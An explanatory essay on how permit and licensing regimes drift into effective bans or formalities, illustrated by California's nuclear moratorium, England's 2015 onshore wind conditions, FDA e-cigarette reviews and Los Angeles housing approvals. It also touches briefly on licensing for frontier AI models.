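# When conditional approval becomes a ban or a formality: permitting histories and frontier AI licensing

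## What conditional approval is, and how to tell when it has failed

A conditional approval regime forbids an activity until an authority finds that the applicant meets stated conditions. Building permits, reactor licences and approvals of new medicines all work this way. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, local, state and federal agencies in the United States issue millions of permits for actions that the law otherwise prohibits. Lawmakers tend to choose this arrangement when they want to allow the safe forms of an activity but see no way to tell them from the dangerous forms without checking each case first.

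Some of these regimes become effective bans, where the law allows approval but almost nobody obtains it or tries to. Others become formalities, where review almost never changes what goes ahead or on what terms. Either can happen without any change to the statute, so reading the statute is a poor way to tell whether it has happened.

In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, an owner who needs a permit to build a house may not start work without one, however good the plans are. The building authority must issue the permit if the project doesn't conflict with any of the public-law rules the authority has to check. According to *Rechtliche Grundlagen des Verwaltungshandelns* (Labrenz, 2018), a textbook for German federal civil servants, the permit gives the owner a right to build, lifts the statutory ban, and establishes with binding force that the project complies with planning and building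 law.

Once granted, the permit also protects the owner. To revoke a lawful permit, the authority needs a ground set out in statute and must act on it within a year. If the permit was unlawful but the owner relied on it in good faith, the authority can still cancel it but has to pay compensation. Schreiber (2000), in *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*, a legal study of environmental permits, accordingly names control and stability as the permit's two main functions. Economists and reformers usually discuss control, but stability may matter as much to anyone about to borrow money against a project.

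American lawyers define permits a little differently. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as a discretionary administrative act, based in statute and open to review by a court, that grants permission for something a statute would otherwise prohibit. It places permits on a line between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it, and permits near either end closely resemble the exemption or prohibition beside them. The German building permit fits this definition awkwardly because the official has no discretion once the plans comply, and German law treats that lack of discretion as the key point.

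### Two kinds of ban in German law

German administrative lawyers sort these rules by whether the legislature considers the activity acceptable. Under a preventive ban with reserved permission, it does, and the ban exists only so that an official can review the plans before work begins. A qualified applicant has a right to the permit and can go to court to get it. Under a repressive ban with reserved exemption, the legislature considers the activity itself undesirable. An official may grant an exception in an unusual case, but the applicant is entitled only to a lawful exercise of that discretion.

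The same house can fall under either. If the plot lies beside a motorway, the Federal Trunk Roads Act, which Labrenz quotes, forbids building within 40 metres of the edge of the carriageway. The road authority can allow an exception, for instance where the ban would cause a hardship that the legislature did not intend, but the owner has no claim to one merely because the house is sound. Ten exceptions a year would be a good result for the motorway rule, but ten building permits a year would be a disaster for a city of a million people, so the number alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

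Lawyers trace the doctrine to Otto Mayer and Richard Thoma, and usually distinguish the two types of ban by the applicant's legal position and by whether the activity is socially harmful. Schreiber doubts both tests. An official who must judge whether an applicant is "reliable" has much of the freedom of an official with open discretion, and people with different values disagree about what is harmful. Schreiber keeps two types of ban but distinguishes them by how much of the decision the legislature has left to the administration.

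This seems a fair criticism of legal classification. It is also useful, because if a vague condition gives officials nearly the powers that discretion would, a regime can move from the preventive type to the repressive type without anyone amending it.

### Drift, and what does not count as drift

Drift is a change in what a regime does in practice without a matching change in its declared purpose. A regime can drift from a preventive ban towards a repressive one, so that officials still accept applications and ministers still describe the activity as welcome, but approvals come to look like favours. It can also drift towards a rubber stamp. Biber and Ruhl give an American example from Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, under which regulators have occasionally issued permits to surface coal mines after the fact, including to developers who may not have known they needed one. This avoided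 a political fight but may have greatly weakened deterrence.

Rising demands on applicants do not prove drift. In the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor challenged the reactor's licence, and a lower court doubted that parliament had set clear enough criteria. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The judges upheld this wording and compared it with two milder standards that a statute can use. The first, generally recognised technical rules, lags behind new technology. The second, the state of the art, keeps up better but leaves agencies and courts more to determine. Because the Act referred to existing scientific knowledge instead, the precautions it requires grow as that knowledge grows.

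Under such a statute, a reactor that passed in 1970 might properly fail in 1980, as parliament intended. But in the same judgment, the German Constitutional Court held that the Act permits a licence even though nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still where the harm would be more serious, but it need not be zero. An authority that insisted on zero would turn the licensing requirement into a ban that parliament did not enact.

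A moratorium that stops all applications is working as lawmakers intended, so it differs from a permit scheme that has drifted into a ban. The case is harder to classify when a legislature wants a ban, lacks the votes for one, and writes a permit scheme that it expects nobody to satisfy. Strictly speaking, this isn't drift, because practice has matched the legislature's wishes from the start and only the declared purpose is false. Intent is hard to prove, but the timing of approvals is some evidence of it. Approvals that are near zero from the start suggest design, while a decline from a high level over fifteen years, under an unchanged text, suggests drift.

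### The applicant's calculation

A regime can become an effective ban without refusing anyone, and a little arithmetic is enough to see how. Before filing, a firm compares what approval is worth with what it costs to ask. It applies only if

q·V/(1+r)^T > C

where q is the chance of approval, V is the value of the approved project to the firm (after the costs of building and running it), r is the yearly discount rate, T is the number of years until the decision, and C is the cost of applying. The division by (1+r)^T reflects the fact that money in six years is worth less than money now.

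Let V be 100 and r be 10%. If a regime approves nine in ten applicants after one year and applying costs 20, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 / 1.1, or about 82. That is about four times the cost, so firms apply. If the chance of approval falls to 0.6, the wait grows to six years and the cost rises to 40, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 / 1.77, or about 34. That is less than the cost, so no firm with a project of this size applies, and the authority has no refusals to report.

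The intermediate cases are instructive.

| Chance of approval | Years of waiting | Cost of applying | Expected value | Does the firm apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20 | 82 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 6 | 20 | 51 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1 | 20 | 55 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | 40 | 82 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 6 | 20 | 34 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 6 | 40 | 51 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1 | 40 | 55 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 6 | 40 | 34 | No |

The application is still worth making after any one or two of the three changes, but not after all three. If one office sets the paperwork, another controls staffing and a third decides cases, each can show that its own change was tolerable.

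Whether an owner files also depends on the size of the project. On the bad terms, a project must be worth more than about 118 before its owner will file, compared with about 24 on the good terms. Biber and Ruhl likewise argue that permits weigh most on small applicants because much of the cost is fixed, while firms that already hold a permit know the process and have most of the information they need. The same regime can therefore effectively ban newcomers while only inconveniencing incumbents.

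The formula assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, that it pays the whole cost at the start, and that V stays constant during the wait. If a product ages quickly, V falls during the wait, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If V fell by 20% a year on top of the discounting, a six-year wait would reduce the 34 to about 9.

### Why approval rates mislead

The most common statistic about a permitting regime is the share of applications it approves, but that share can rise while the number of approved projects falls. Suppose 100 firms each have a project worth 100 if approved, and they discount future value at 10% a year. Ten of the projects are excellent and have a 95% chance of approval, and the other ninety are ordinary and have a 60% chance. When the wait is one year and applying costs 20, all 100 firms apply and the authority approves about 64 projects. Then the wait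 grows to six years and the cost to 40, while reviewers stay just as strict. An excellent project now has a discounted expected value of about 54, so it is still worth filing. An ordinary one has an expected value of about 34, which is less than the cost of applying, so those ninety firms don't apply. The approval rate rises from 64% to 95%, and the number of approved projects falls from about 64 to nine or ten.

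A minister could present that as a liberalisation.

A low approval rate can also mislead. If applying is almost free, with a cost of 1 and a wait of six months, anyone with better than about a 1% chance of approval will apply. If 300 applicants with a 2% chance join the original hundred, the authority approves about 70 projects out of 400. Its approval rate of 17% looks strict, but more projects go ahead than under any of the other terms.

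A 95% approval rate could also come from a regime that rubber-stamps applications, or from a demanding one whose standards are so clear that applicants fix their plans before filing. The rate is even harder to interpret under what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit, where the agency assesses a whole category of activity in advance and lets anyone within it proceed with little or no application. Hardly anyone fails, though the advance assessment may have been rigorous. Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits where the risk of harm is low and varies little from case to case, and individual review where both the risk and its variation are high.

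### Better measures

Researchers can start with how many applications the authority received, how many applicants abandoned, and how many potential applicants never filed. The authority's files should show the first two. Abandoned applications deserve more attention than they usually get, because applicants often withdraw when an official signals that refusal is likely, and refusal statistics leave those withdrawals out. Researchers have to estimate the applications that were never filed from the number before the rules changed, from what the same firms file in neighbouring jurisdictions, or from surveys of firms that looked into applying and gave up. Weak demand can also reduce applications, so prices are a useful check. If buyers pay far more for an approved project than it costs to build, and applications still fall, weak demand is a poor explanation.

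Waiting times should be judged from the whole distribution, including cases still undecided. An authority that decides eighty simple cases in six months each and leaves twenty difficult ones undecided for five years can report an average of six months, because the average covers only decided cases. Waiting time should also be counted from the day the applicant first files. In many regimes the clock starts only after a completeness check, a preliminary decision that the application contains enough information for the review period to begin.

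Two authorities with the same average decision time can also affect firms differently. Suppose one decides every case in six years, and the other decides half its cases in one year and half in eleven. A firm that can wait and has a 60% chance of approval does slightly better under the erratic authority, with an expected value of 38 against 34, because early approvals are worth so much. A firm whose option to buy the land expires after seven years does worse under the erratic authority, with an expected value of 27, because half the approvals would arrive too late to use.

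A third measure is how often review changes a project. If approved projects almost always match the first application in design and terms, the review may be a formality, or applicants may have learned the standards. An auditor can tell which by submitting test applications with known defects, or by comparing plans from before and after the regime began. Only changes that affect the harm in question should count, because a review that is a formality can still produce many trivial amendments.

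Harm among approved projects is the measure closest to the regime's purpose, but it is often the hardest to interpret. It has to be compared with harm from the same activity before review began or in places without review. Somebody also has to keep the records. Biber and Ruhl note that under a general permit with no duty to notify, the agency does not know who is carrying on the activity at all. Where accidents are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, since thirty approved projects without an accident are statistically compatible with a true accident rate of nearly 10% per project. A de facto ban will also show no harm among approved projects, because no projects are approved, so the measure has to be read alongside an estimate of the benefits that people went without.

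No single measure can show whether conditional approval has failed, and it can become a ban and a formality at the same time. A regime that requires enormous paperwork but reviews it superficially will keep out small firms with sound projects and approve large firms with unsound ones, though its approval rate would look healthy.

Lawmakers now propose licences of this kind for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of the bills define these models by the computing power used to train them. Such a licence could keep useful systems from the people they would help, or it could officially approve unsafe ones.

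## Conditions that no applicant can meet

The criteria in a conditional approval regime can reduce the chance of approval to zero, or so close to zero that nobody files, even if filing is cheap, decisions are quick and officials are fair. California did this to nuclear power in 1976 by making its approval of new plants depend on a federal decision.

### California's wait for a waste disposal method

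Since 1974, a utility that wants to build a large power plant in California has had to apply to the state's Energy Commission. The commission had up to 12 months to review a notice of intention and up to 18 months to review the application that followed. In 1976 the legislature added a condition for nuclear plants. The commission may not certify a new one until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists, and that the federal government has approved it.

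*Section 25524.2* (2019), as reproduced by LegalFix, is lenient in one respect, because it doesn't require a disposal site to be open when the commission makes its finding. But the commission must then report to the legislature, where either house can reject the finding by majority vote within 100 legislative days. In the meantime, the commission must keep accepting and processing applications but can't grant any, so a utility could pass every other part of the review and still not get a certificate.

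San Diego Gas and Electric came close to doing so. According to San Diego State University's archive guide, *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*, the company bought desert land near Blythe in 1975 and filed its notice for two 950-megawatt reactors in February 1976. In December 1977 the commission gave the $3 billion project preliminary approval but halved its size. The approval carried 49 conditions, according to *California's N-power fate turns on Sundesert outcome*, a trade article of the time. A month later the commission urged the legislature not to exempt Sundesert from the 1976 law. It objected to the waste that any nuclear plant would produce, not to this plant in particular. The state Senate voted 21 to 10 for an exemption, an Assembly committee rejected it, and the project ended.

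The company could survey earthquake faults or accept a smaller plant, but it could not approve a disposal method on the federal government's behalf. The condition also deterred other utilities. Pacific Gas and Electric had spent at least $10 million on a plant before filing a notice of intention, and new plants had to be planned 12 to 14 years ahead. A federal trial judge found that the law made further investment an unreasonable risk.

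Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued, arguing that federal law barred the state from imposing the condition. They lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983). The Court held that the federal government alone regulates radiation safety, which it does through reactor licensing, while states decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it and whether the cost is acceptable. A state could therefore impose a moratorium for economic reasons but not for safety reasons.

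California said its reason was economic. Without permanent disposal, spent fuel would fill the storage pools at each reactor, and the owner might face unpredictable costs or have to shut down. The utilities replied that the statute did not mention costs. The justices answered that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the federal government had settled on a method. The utilities also pointed out that the law grew out of Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that cited the threat of harm to California's land and people. The justices declined to look for the legislature's true motive. They said that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state determined to stop nuclear construction could do so anyway by refusing each plant on economic grounds.

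Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed with the result but would have let a state refuse nuclear plants out of fear of an accident. In his view, the state decides whether to build reactors, and federal regulators decide how to build and run them safely. This approach seems more candid, because the majority's rule gives a legislature worried about safety a reason to describe its concerns as economic. According to SDSU, the commission's January 1978 report opposing Sundesert's exemption had concluded that nuclear plants were unsafe because of their waste.

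It is harder to say whether legislators intended a ban. Approvals were at zero from the start, which usually suggests that they did. But most utilities supported the 1976 laws, hoping to avoid the stricter Proposition 15, which voters then rejected. The utilities probably would not have done so if they had expected the condition to last fifty years. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026) recalls that federal officials had long promised a solution to the waste problem would come soon. Congress later told the government to start taking spent fuel by 1998. Some supporters of the laws probably wanted a ban and others a pause, and the wording was acceptable to both groups.

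The applicants could not lift the condition themselves. Federal agencies could have done so by approving a disposal method, or the state legislature by repealing the law. Congress came close in 1982, when the US Senate adopted an amendment declaring that such legal requirements for a disposal technology had been satisfied. The House removed it, partly to avoid affecting the utilities' lawsuit.

They also did not know exactly what evidence would be enough. In 1983 the justices remarked that it would be useful to know what California would count as a demonstrated technology. According to *AB 2647* (2026), a June bill analysis by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, neither the commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever found that such a technology exists. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent waste site, but technical, legal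 and managerial problems stalled the project.

The law is still in force. LegiScan's *CA AB305* records that a bill to amend it failed on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reported that Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced another bill, AB 2647, later that month to let California approve reactor technologies that the federal government had licensed since 2005. In May, ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that legislators had turned this bill into a study. *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026), a September 30 announcement from the governor's office, said that he had signed AB 2647.

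The ban had also discouraged the state from studying nuclear power. According to Calderon's statement in the Senate committee's analysis, state agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 modelling of a clean electricity system because of the moratorium. The state therefore lacked information that might have justified changing the law. The June version of the bill explicitly allowed the agencies to evaluate nuclear power despite the prohibition. California's statutes still declare a policy of encouraging nuclear energy "wherever feasible".

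The law's defenders have a serious case. The United States still has no disposal site for high-level waste, as the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 925* (2026) notes, so the fact behind the condition has not changed. Opponents of AB 2647 also argue that nobody can fully account for a plant's costs while its waste has nowhere to go. A legislature could reasonably decide to wait. The 1976 law's weakness is that it set no date for reconsidering the wait and required nobody to end it. It also exempted plants already planned or under construction, including Diablo Canyon, which opened in the 1980s and still produces waste and almost 9% of the electricity generated in the state.

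### English wind farms and local backing

On June 18, 2015, the UK government told planning authorities in England to approve wind turbines only if two conditions were met. The site had to be in an area that a local or neighbourhood plan identified as suitable for wind energy. The developer also had to show, after consultation, that it had "fully addressed" the planning impacts raised by affected communities and that the proposal therefore had their backing. A minister read both conditions to a committee the next year, in Parallel Parliament's *Energy Bill [Lords] (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2016). The rule applied even to a single turbine, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Wind Power* (2015).

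A developer could not meet the first condition on its own, because councils and neighbourhood groups write the plans. A new local plan often takes years, and a council could not meet the condition with maps of favourable wind alone, according to the official statement in Hansard (2015). If a developer had already filed an application and the plan identified no suitable sites, the council could approve the project on the second condition alone.

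The second condition gave objectors something close to a veto, though not a formal one. Hansard shows that the government left it to the planning authority to judge whether a proposal had local backing, so a council could in principle approve a project that some neighbours still opposed. But the rule did not define the affected community or how much opposition was too much. A developer can answer a complaint about noise by moving a turbine or limiting its hours, but if neighbours object to seeing turbines at all, the developer can fully address the complaint only by not building.

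English authorities approved several hundred turbines in the five years to 2015, but only about twenty between 2016 and 2020, a fall of roughly 96%. Applications also fell sharply, since few developers would pay for ecological surveys and consultation on a site that no plan had allocated.

The loss of subsidies also contributed to the fall and would have ended some projects under any planning rule. *Written statement to Parliament*, issued the same day, set out the government's commitment to end new subsidies for onshore wind, and The Knowledge Exchange Blog (2016) reports that existing support closed a year early, in April 2016. Scottish developers lost the same subsidies, but they worked under a different planning policy, and Scotland kept approving large wind farms. Scotland is windier, so the comparison is imperfect. The British government also let onshore wind back into its subsidy auctions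 from late 2021, but English approvals barely recovered. The planning conditions therefore seem to explain much of the fall.

In a press release, *Giving local people the final say over onshore wind farms*, ministers presented the rule as local control, but the Conservative manifesto of 2015 promised to "halt the spread of onshore windfarms". Under the rule, a council could not approve a new application on unallocated land without going against national policy, though it could still refuse one. The halt looks intended, because the government could have let each council approve any site it liked if local control had been the only aim. The government also went ahead without assessing the policy's economic or environmental effects, according to DeSmog UK's *Revealed* (2018).

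Ministers could lift the ban as easily as they had imposed it. The government had by then written both conditions into its national planning framework, as Windemer notes in *The impact of the 2015 onshore wind policy change*, but that framework is policy, which ministers can amend without an Act of Parliament. In September 2023 they softened the conditions by allowing other ways to identify sites and asking developers to address local concerns "appropriately" instead of fully. Few developers responded. The new Labour government removed both conditions on July 8, 2024, four days after the general election.

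Developers have since begun to propose large wind farms in England again. Wind farms take years to survey, permit and build, so the number of turbines completed by 2026 is a poor measure of the repeal's effect, and applications are a better early one. Since the end of 2025, projects above 100 megawatts have again needed a national minister's approval. This reverses a 2016 change that moved decisions on large wind farms from the Secretary of State to local authorities (Parallel Parliament, 2016).

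### Flavoured e-cigarettes and a late standard of proof

Almost all applicants can also fail to meet a condition that they could have met, if the authority doesn't make clear what proof it expects until after the application deadline. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes in the United States say this happened to them.

Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to consider the whole population, including how likely tobacco users are to quit and how likely non-users are to start. Fruit and dessert flavours may make both more likely.

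A rough version of the test is

s·b > y·h

where s is the number of extra adult smokers who switch because of the flavour, b is the health benefit of each switch, y is the number of extra young people who start, and h is the harm to each of them. The word "extra" matters a great deal. Suppose a switch does five times as much good as a start does harm, and a mango flavour attracts 1,000 extra young users. It then needs more than 200 extra switchers to pass. If 400 smokers switch to the mango version, it seems to pass easily. But if 300 of them would have switched to a tobacco-flavoured version anyway, s is only 100 and it fails. A survey in which satisfied customers praise the mango flavour cannot separate the 100 from the 400.

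The Act does not fix these weights. It calls for well-controlled investigations where appropriate but lets the FDA accept other valid scientific evidence. The agency brought e-cigarettes under the Act in 2016, and after a lawsuit by health groups, manufacturers had to apply by September 9, 2020. In June 2019 guidance, the FDA told them it did not expect every applicant to run long-term studies and encouraged them to submit plans for keeping their marketing away from young people.

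In August 2021, almost a year after the deadline, the FDA began refusing flavoured products in bulk. Its reviewers looked for a randomised trial, a study following the same users over time, or similarly strong evidence that the flavour helped adult smokers more than a tobacco flavour would. Most applicants had no such evidence. A study that recruits smokers for six months and follows them for a year takes at least eighteen months. The deadline came only fifteen months after the guidance, so even a firm that had guessed the standard on the first day could not have finished such a study in time.

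The FDA has refused more than a million flavoured products. By July 2025 it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, all tobacco or menthol flavoured, and it authorised the first menthol ones only in June 2024. These counts make the review look harsher than it was, because filing for many near-identical liquids was cheap, and one company filed for about 4.5 million products. Still, for the first five years after the application deadline, a maker of fruit or dessert flavours had no successful application to copy.

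Two makers of flavoured liquids took their refusals to court, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. When an agency changes position, it must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider whether people relied on the old position. The justices concluded that the FDA had not changed position on the scientific evidence it required or on the comparison with tobacco flavours, because it had never promised in its guidance that weaker studies would be enough. They sent the case back to the lower court on a narrower question, which was whether the FDA's mistake in calling marketing plans important and then refusing the applications without reading them could have affected the outcome.

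The justices found the refusals consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance, but they did not hold that a careful applicant could have worked out from that guidance which studies to run. An agency can therefore treat applicants lawfully without making clear what evidence they need. Justice Alito's opinion suggested that the agency had been feeling its way towards a position, a description that Justice Sotomayor rejected in a separate concurrence.

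The FDA has a strong public-health defence. In 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students reported vaping in the past month, and most young users chose flavoured products. Congress placed the burden of proof on the companies, so the agency is supposed to refuse an application that lacks evidence of a benefit to adults. The agency would also have struggled to prescribe exact studies in 2019, because the products had hardly been researched. And the menthol authorisations show that a company with good enough data could win approval for a flavour other than tobacco.

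By 2024 the share of middle- and high-school students who vaped had fallen to about 6%. The refusals may have contributed, but they can't explain the whole decline, because shops kept selling large quantities of flavoured disposable e-cigarettes that the FDA had never authorised. Many came from sellers who had not applied. The review was therefore close to a ban for small firms that tried to comply, but it restricted firms that ignored it much less.

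The FDA's refusals seem better explained by a demanding standard that it worked out late than by a hidden plan for a ban. Congress directly prohibited fruit and candy flavours in ordinary cigarettes in the same 2009 Act, but did not do so for e-cigarettes, and the FDA has denied adopting a blanket ban. The agency could have eased the problem without lowering the standard, by describing acceptable studies early and allowing time to complete them. A refused company may also run a better study and apply again, an option California's utilities did not have.

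### How to check whether a condition can be met

Before adopting a condition, its drafters should be able to say what evidence would satisfy it, who can produce it, and by when. They can check by listing every document that the best applicant they can imagine would have to submit. If one of those documents has to come from someone with no duty to provide it, the condition is a ban until that person chooses to do so.

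California's drafters specified that the approval had to come from the federal government, but they set no date for it and described the technology only loosely. They could have required the legislature to vote again after ten years if no approval had come. In England, ministers could have given councils a deadline for allocating land to wind energy and let any council that missed it judge applications case by case. The FDA was right to make companies responsible for the evidence, since a company can study its own product, but it described the evidence too late for them to meet the deadline.

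Sometimes the science is too young for anyone to say what evidence applicants should provide. Lawmakers who want to wait can impose an explicit, temporary ban, require a particular body to write the standard, and set a date for reviewing its progress. Some have proposed pausing advanced AI until rules exist. Such a pause would need the same provisions to avoid continuing by default.

A condition that passes this check will still protect nobody if every applicant can easily produce the required documents, whether or not its product is safe. The drafters should therefore also imagine a dangerous product whose maker has competent lawyers, and ask which of the listed documents that maker could not supply.

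## Case-by-case discretion and written standards in housing

American cities approve housing in two ways. Under discretionary approval, officials judge each case and may refuse a permit or add conditions after the application arrives, so meeting every published condition gives an applicant little security. Under by-right approval, also called ministerial approval, officials must issue the permit once the plans meet written, objective standards. Researchers have been able to compare the two because California has moved one type of home from discretionary to by-right approval over the past forty years, and Los Angeles uses both methods for similar apartment buildings.

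### How a city adds cost without refusing

In Los Angeles, a project needs discretionary approval if it has 50 or more homes or asks for an exception to the zoning rules. Exceptions are so common that about three-quarters of projects with 20 to 49 homes go through the process too, according to Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*

After a developer files an application, the planning department can ask for further studies, such as of traffic or shadows. The developer pays for the studies and for holding the land in the meantime. On a $5 million site financed at 8%, six months of interest costs $200,000. Staff then negotiate over the design. If a planner would rather recommend five storeys than six, the developer will often redraw the plans even though nothing has been refused, because the recommendation carries weight at the hearing.

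The city must give neighbours within 300 feet at least 30 days' notice of that hearing (Kestelman 2025, *Effects of Transit-Oriented Incentive Programs*). Some projects need two or more hearings. If objectors turn up, commissioners can postpone the case or attach conditions, such as more parking or a smaller top floor. The planning department, an appointed commission or the City Council makes the final decision, depending on the project. When the council decides, the other members usually defer to the one whose district contains the site, according to California YIMBY (2023), a group that campaigns for more housing. This gives a single politician valuable influence that could be sold to developers. In January 2024 a federal judge sentenced José Huizar, a former head of the council's planning committee, to 13 years in prison for a scheme that included taking bribes from developers.

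Developers find it especially hard to refuse conditions imposed late in the process. Suppose approval is worth $3 million to a developer and applying costs $1 million. By the hearing, the developer has already spent the $1 million and will accept conditions costing up to $3 million. Before filing, the same developer would have accepted no more than $2 million. If commissioners usually attach $2.5 million of conditions, developers who have already filed will agree to them, but those who expect them will not file, so the city deters projects without refusing any application.

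Los Angeles refuses few apartment projects. Kestelman estimated from 2004 to 2017 applications that projects had, on average, about an 89% chance of approval and about a 20% chance of being appealed. But Soltas and Gruber cite surveys of California planners that suggest developers often abandon proposals during review.

### California's second homes

An accessory dwelling unit (ADU) is a small home added to a lot that already has a house, such as a converted garage or a cottage in the back garden. Under a 1982 state law, California cities could require a conditional use permit for each one, which required a public hearing. They could also set a minimum lot size, demand extra parking and require the owner to live on the property. A city that made formal findings of harm could ban ADUs altogether.

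In 2002 the legislature abolished the hearing. From July 2003 cities had to approve an ADU by right if it met their standards, but they still wrote the standards. Suppose 40% of a city's lots are large enough, 40% have room for two more parking spaces, and 70% of owners would promise in the property's deed that the owner will always live there. If these are independent, only about 11% of owners qualify, even though officials have no discretion. The promise is burdensome because an owner who moves away for work can't rent out both homes, and neither can a bank that takes over the property after a default. Margaret Brinig and Nicole Stelle Garnett described such local resistance in a 2013 law article, which *Evaluating California's Accessory Dwelling Unit Reforms* cites.

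In 2016 the legislature ended the local power to ban ADUs, limited parking requirements, and abolished them within half a mile of public transport. In 2019 it barred cities from setting a minimum lot size for ADUs and suspended for five years their power to require new owners to live on site, a suspension that later became permanent. Cities also had to allow a unit of at least 800 square feet, whatever their other limits on building size, if it was no more than 16 feet high and stood four feet from the side and rear boundaries.

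The table shows the number of ADUs permitted across California and in Orange County, south of Los Angeles. The statewide numbers come from figures that cities report to the state's Department of Housing and Community Development (HCD).

| Period | California | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2016 | 1,336 in 2016 | 211 in twelve years |
| 2017 | 5,154 | 65 |
| 2018–2021 | about 52,000 | 1,783 |
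| 2022 | 25,150 | 952 |
| 2023 | 27,919 | 1,491 |
| 2024 | 30,231 | 1,490 |

The state figures for 2016 and 2017 come from Casita Coalition's *California Reaches Major Housing Milestone*, those for 2022 and 2023 from California HCD's *Results*, and the one for 2024 from California Insider's *Inside the Backyard Housing Boom in California*. The county figures come from Cal State Fullerton's *Orange County, California 2005-2024 Accessory Dwelling Unit Activity*. The estimate for 2018 to 2021 subtracts the figures for 2016, 2017 and 2022 from the total of 83,865 for 2016 to 2022 in California YIMBY's *How YIMBYs Helped Kick Off a California Building Boom*. California YIMBY also puts growth over those years at 15,334%, which would imply only about 160 permits in 2016. Casita Coalition's figure for 2016 is 1,336, which makes the increase by 2022 about nineteenfold.

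Orange County has about three million people, but for twelve years under the 2002 law it added fewer than 20 ADUs a year. This is most likely because the 2002 law changed who decided on applications, but the legislature didn't change what owners had to show until 2016 and 2019. Weak demand can't fully explain the low numbers, because the count begins in 2005, near the top of a housing boom. Low interest rates alone didn't drive the later growth either, since permits kept rising across the state in 2023, when mortgage rates were high.

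Rising rents probably contributed too, and some of the new permits must have legalised units that owners had already built without permission. The state's rules were not the only barrier. *Evaluating California's Accessory Dwelling Unit Reforms* reports that between 2018 and 2021, cities with more homeowners' associations, which can impose private building rules, permitted fewer ADUs. Still, by 2024 ADUs made up about a quarter of the state's new housing.

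### Do by-right projects move faster?

The two methods are hard to compare because developers partly choose between them. A developer with a plain building and friendly neighbours can design it to fit the rules, while one with an awkward site may need an exception. The by-right building will then get its permit sooner, but it might have done so even if both projects had gone through the same method.

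A Los Angeles programme called Transit Oriented Communities reduced this problem. From September 2017, developers near major transit stops could build more homes with less parking if they reserved some for people on lower incomes. Many projects with 50 or more homes could also skip discretionary review, so size no longer determined how a project was approved. *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2022) covers about 350 apartment projects permitted between January 2018 and March 2020, inside and outside the programme. By-right projects got their permits 28% faster, after adjusting for project and neighbourhood characteristics, and their waiting times varied less.

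Manville, Gray and colleagues acknowledge some selection bias, and the unadjusted median approval times in their policy brief, *By Transit, By-Right*, suggest that it could matter. Outside the programme, by-right projects took 492 days and discretionary ones 731, a gap of 239 days. Inside it, they took 434 and 487 days, a gap of 53. The smaller gap may be the fairer comparison, since both groups had accepted the programme's terms, though it doesn't account for differences in project size. The sample also has a bias in the other direction, because it includes only projects that obtained a permit and so leaves out any that failed during discretionary review. Nolan Gray, one of the four researchers, was also research director at California YIMBY, as the group's own summary, *Time is Money, and Money is Housing*, notes.

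Gabriel and Kung (2024) reached a similar estimate with more data in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*. They examined 2,677 apartment projects that received city building permits between January 2010 and November 2022. Approval took 652 days on average, counted from the first planning or permit application. Projects that needed no planning approval took 197 fewer days than comparable ones that did, a difference equal to about 30% of the average. This sample also leaves out projects that were abandoned before getting a permit or whose permits had expired.

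### Does faster approval produce more housing?

Gabriel and Kung went on to simulate a 25% cut in approval times. Projects already under way would have finished sooner, which would have raised the number of homes completed by November 2022 by 11.9%. Developers might also have started more projects. To estimate how many, the researchers compared the city's 15 council districts over time, and found fewer new projects where recent approvals had been slow or unpredictable. With this effect included, the gain rises to 33%. (Their formula gives 35% when applied to the components they publish, so "about a third" is precise enough.)

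The 11.9% is the more reliable number because it takes the list of projects as given. A district where approvals slow down may also be changing in other ways that put developers off. Gabriel and Kung warn that they ignore effects on prices, and that opponents of a building might find other ways to delay it. In their data, waiting for new underground electrical connections caused almost as much total delay as the need for planning approval.

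Kestelman tested the link to supply more directly. The transit programme applied only within half a mile of a major stop, so Kestelman compared land just inside the boundary with similar land just outside. Developers proposed more homes on the inside, but the number of homes with building permits did not rise significantly. The programme did increase the number of buildings that reserved some homes for people on lower incomes.

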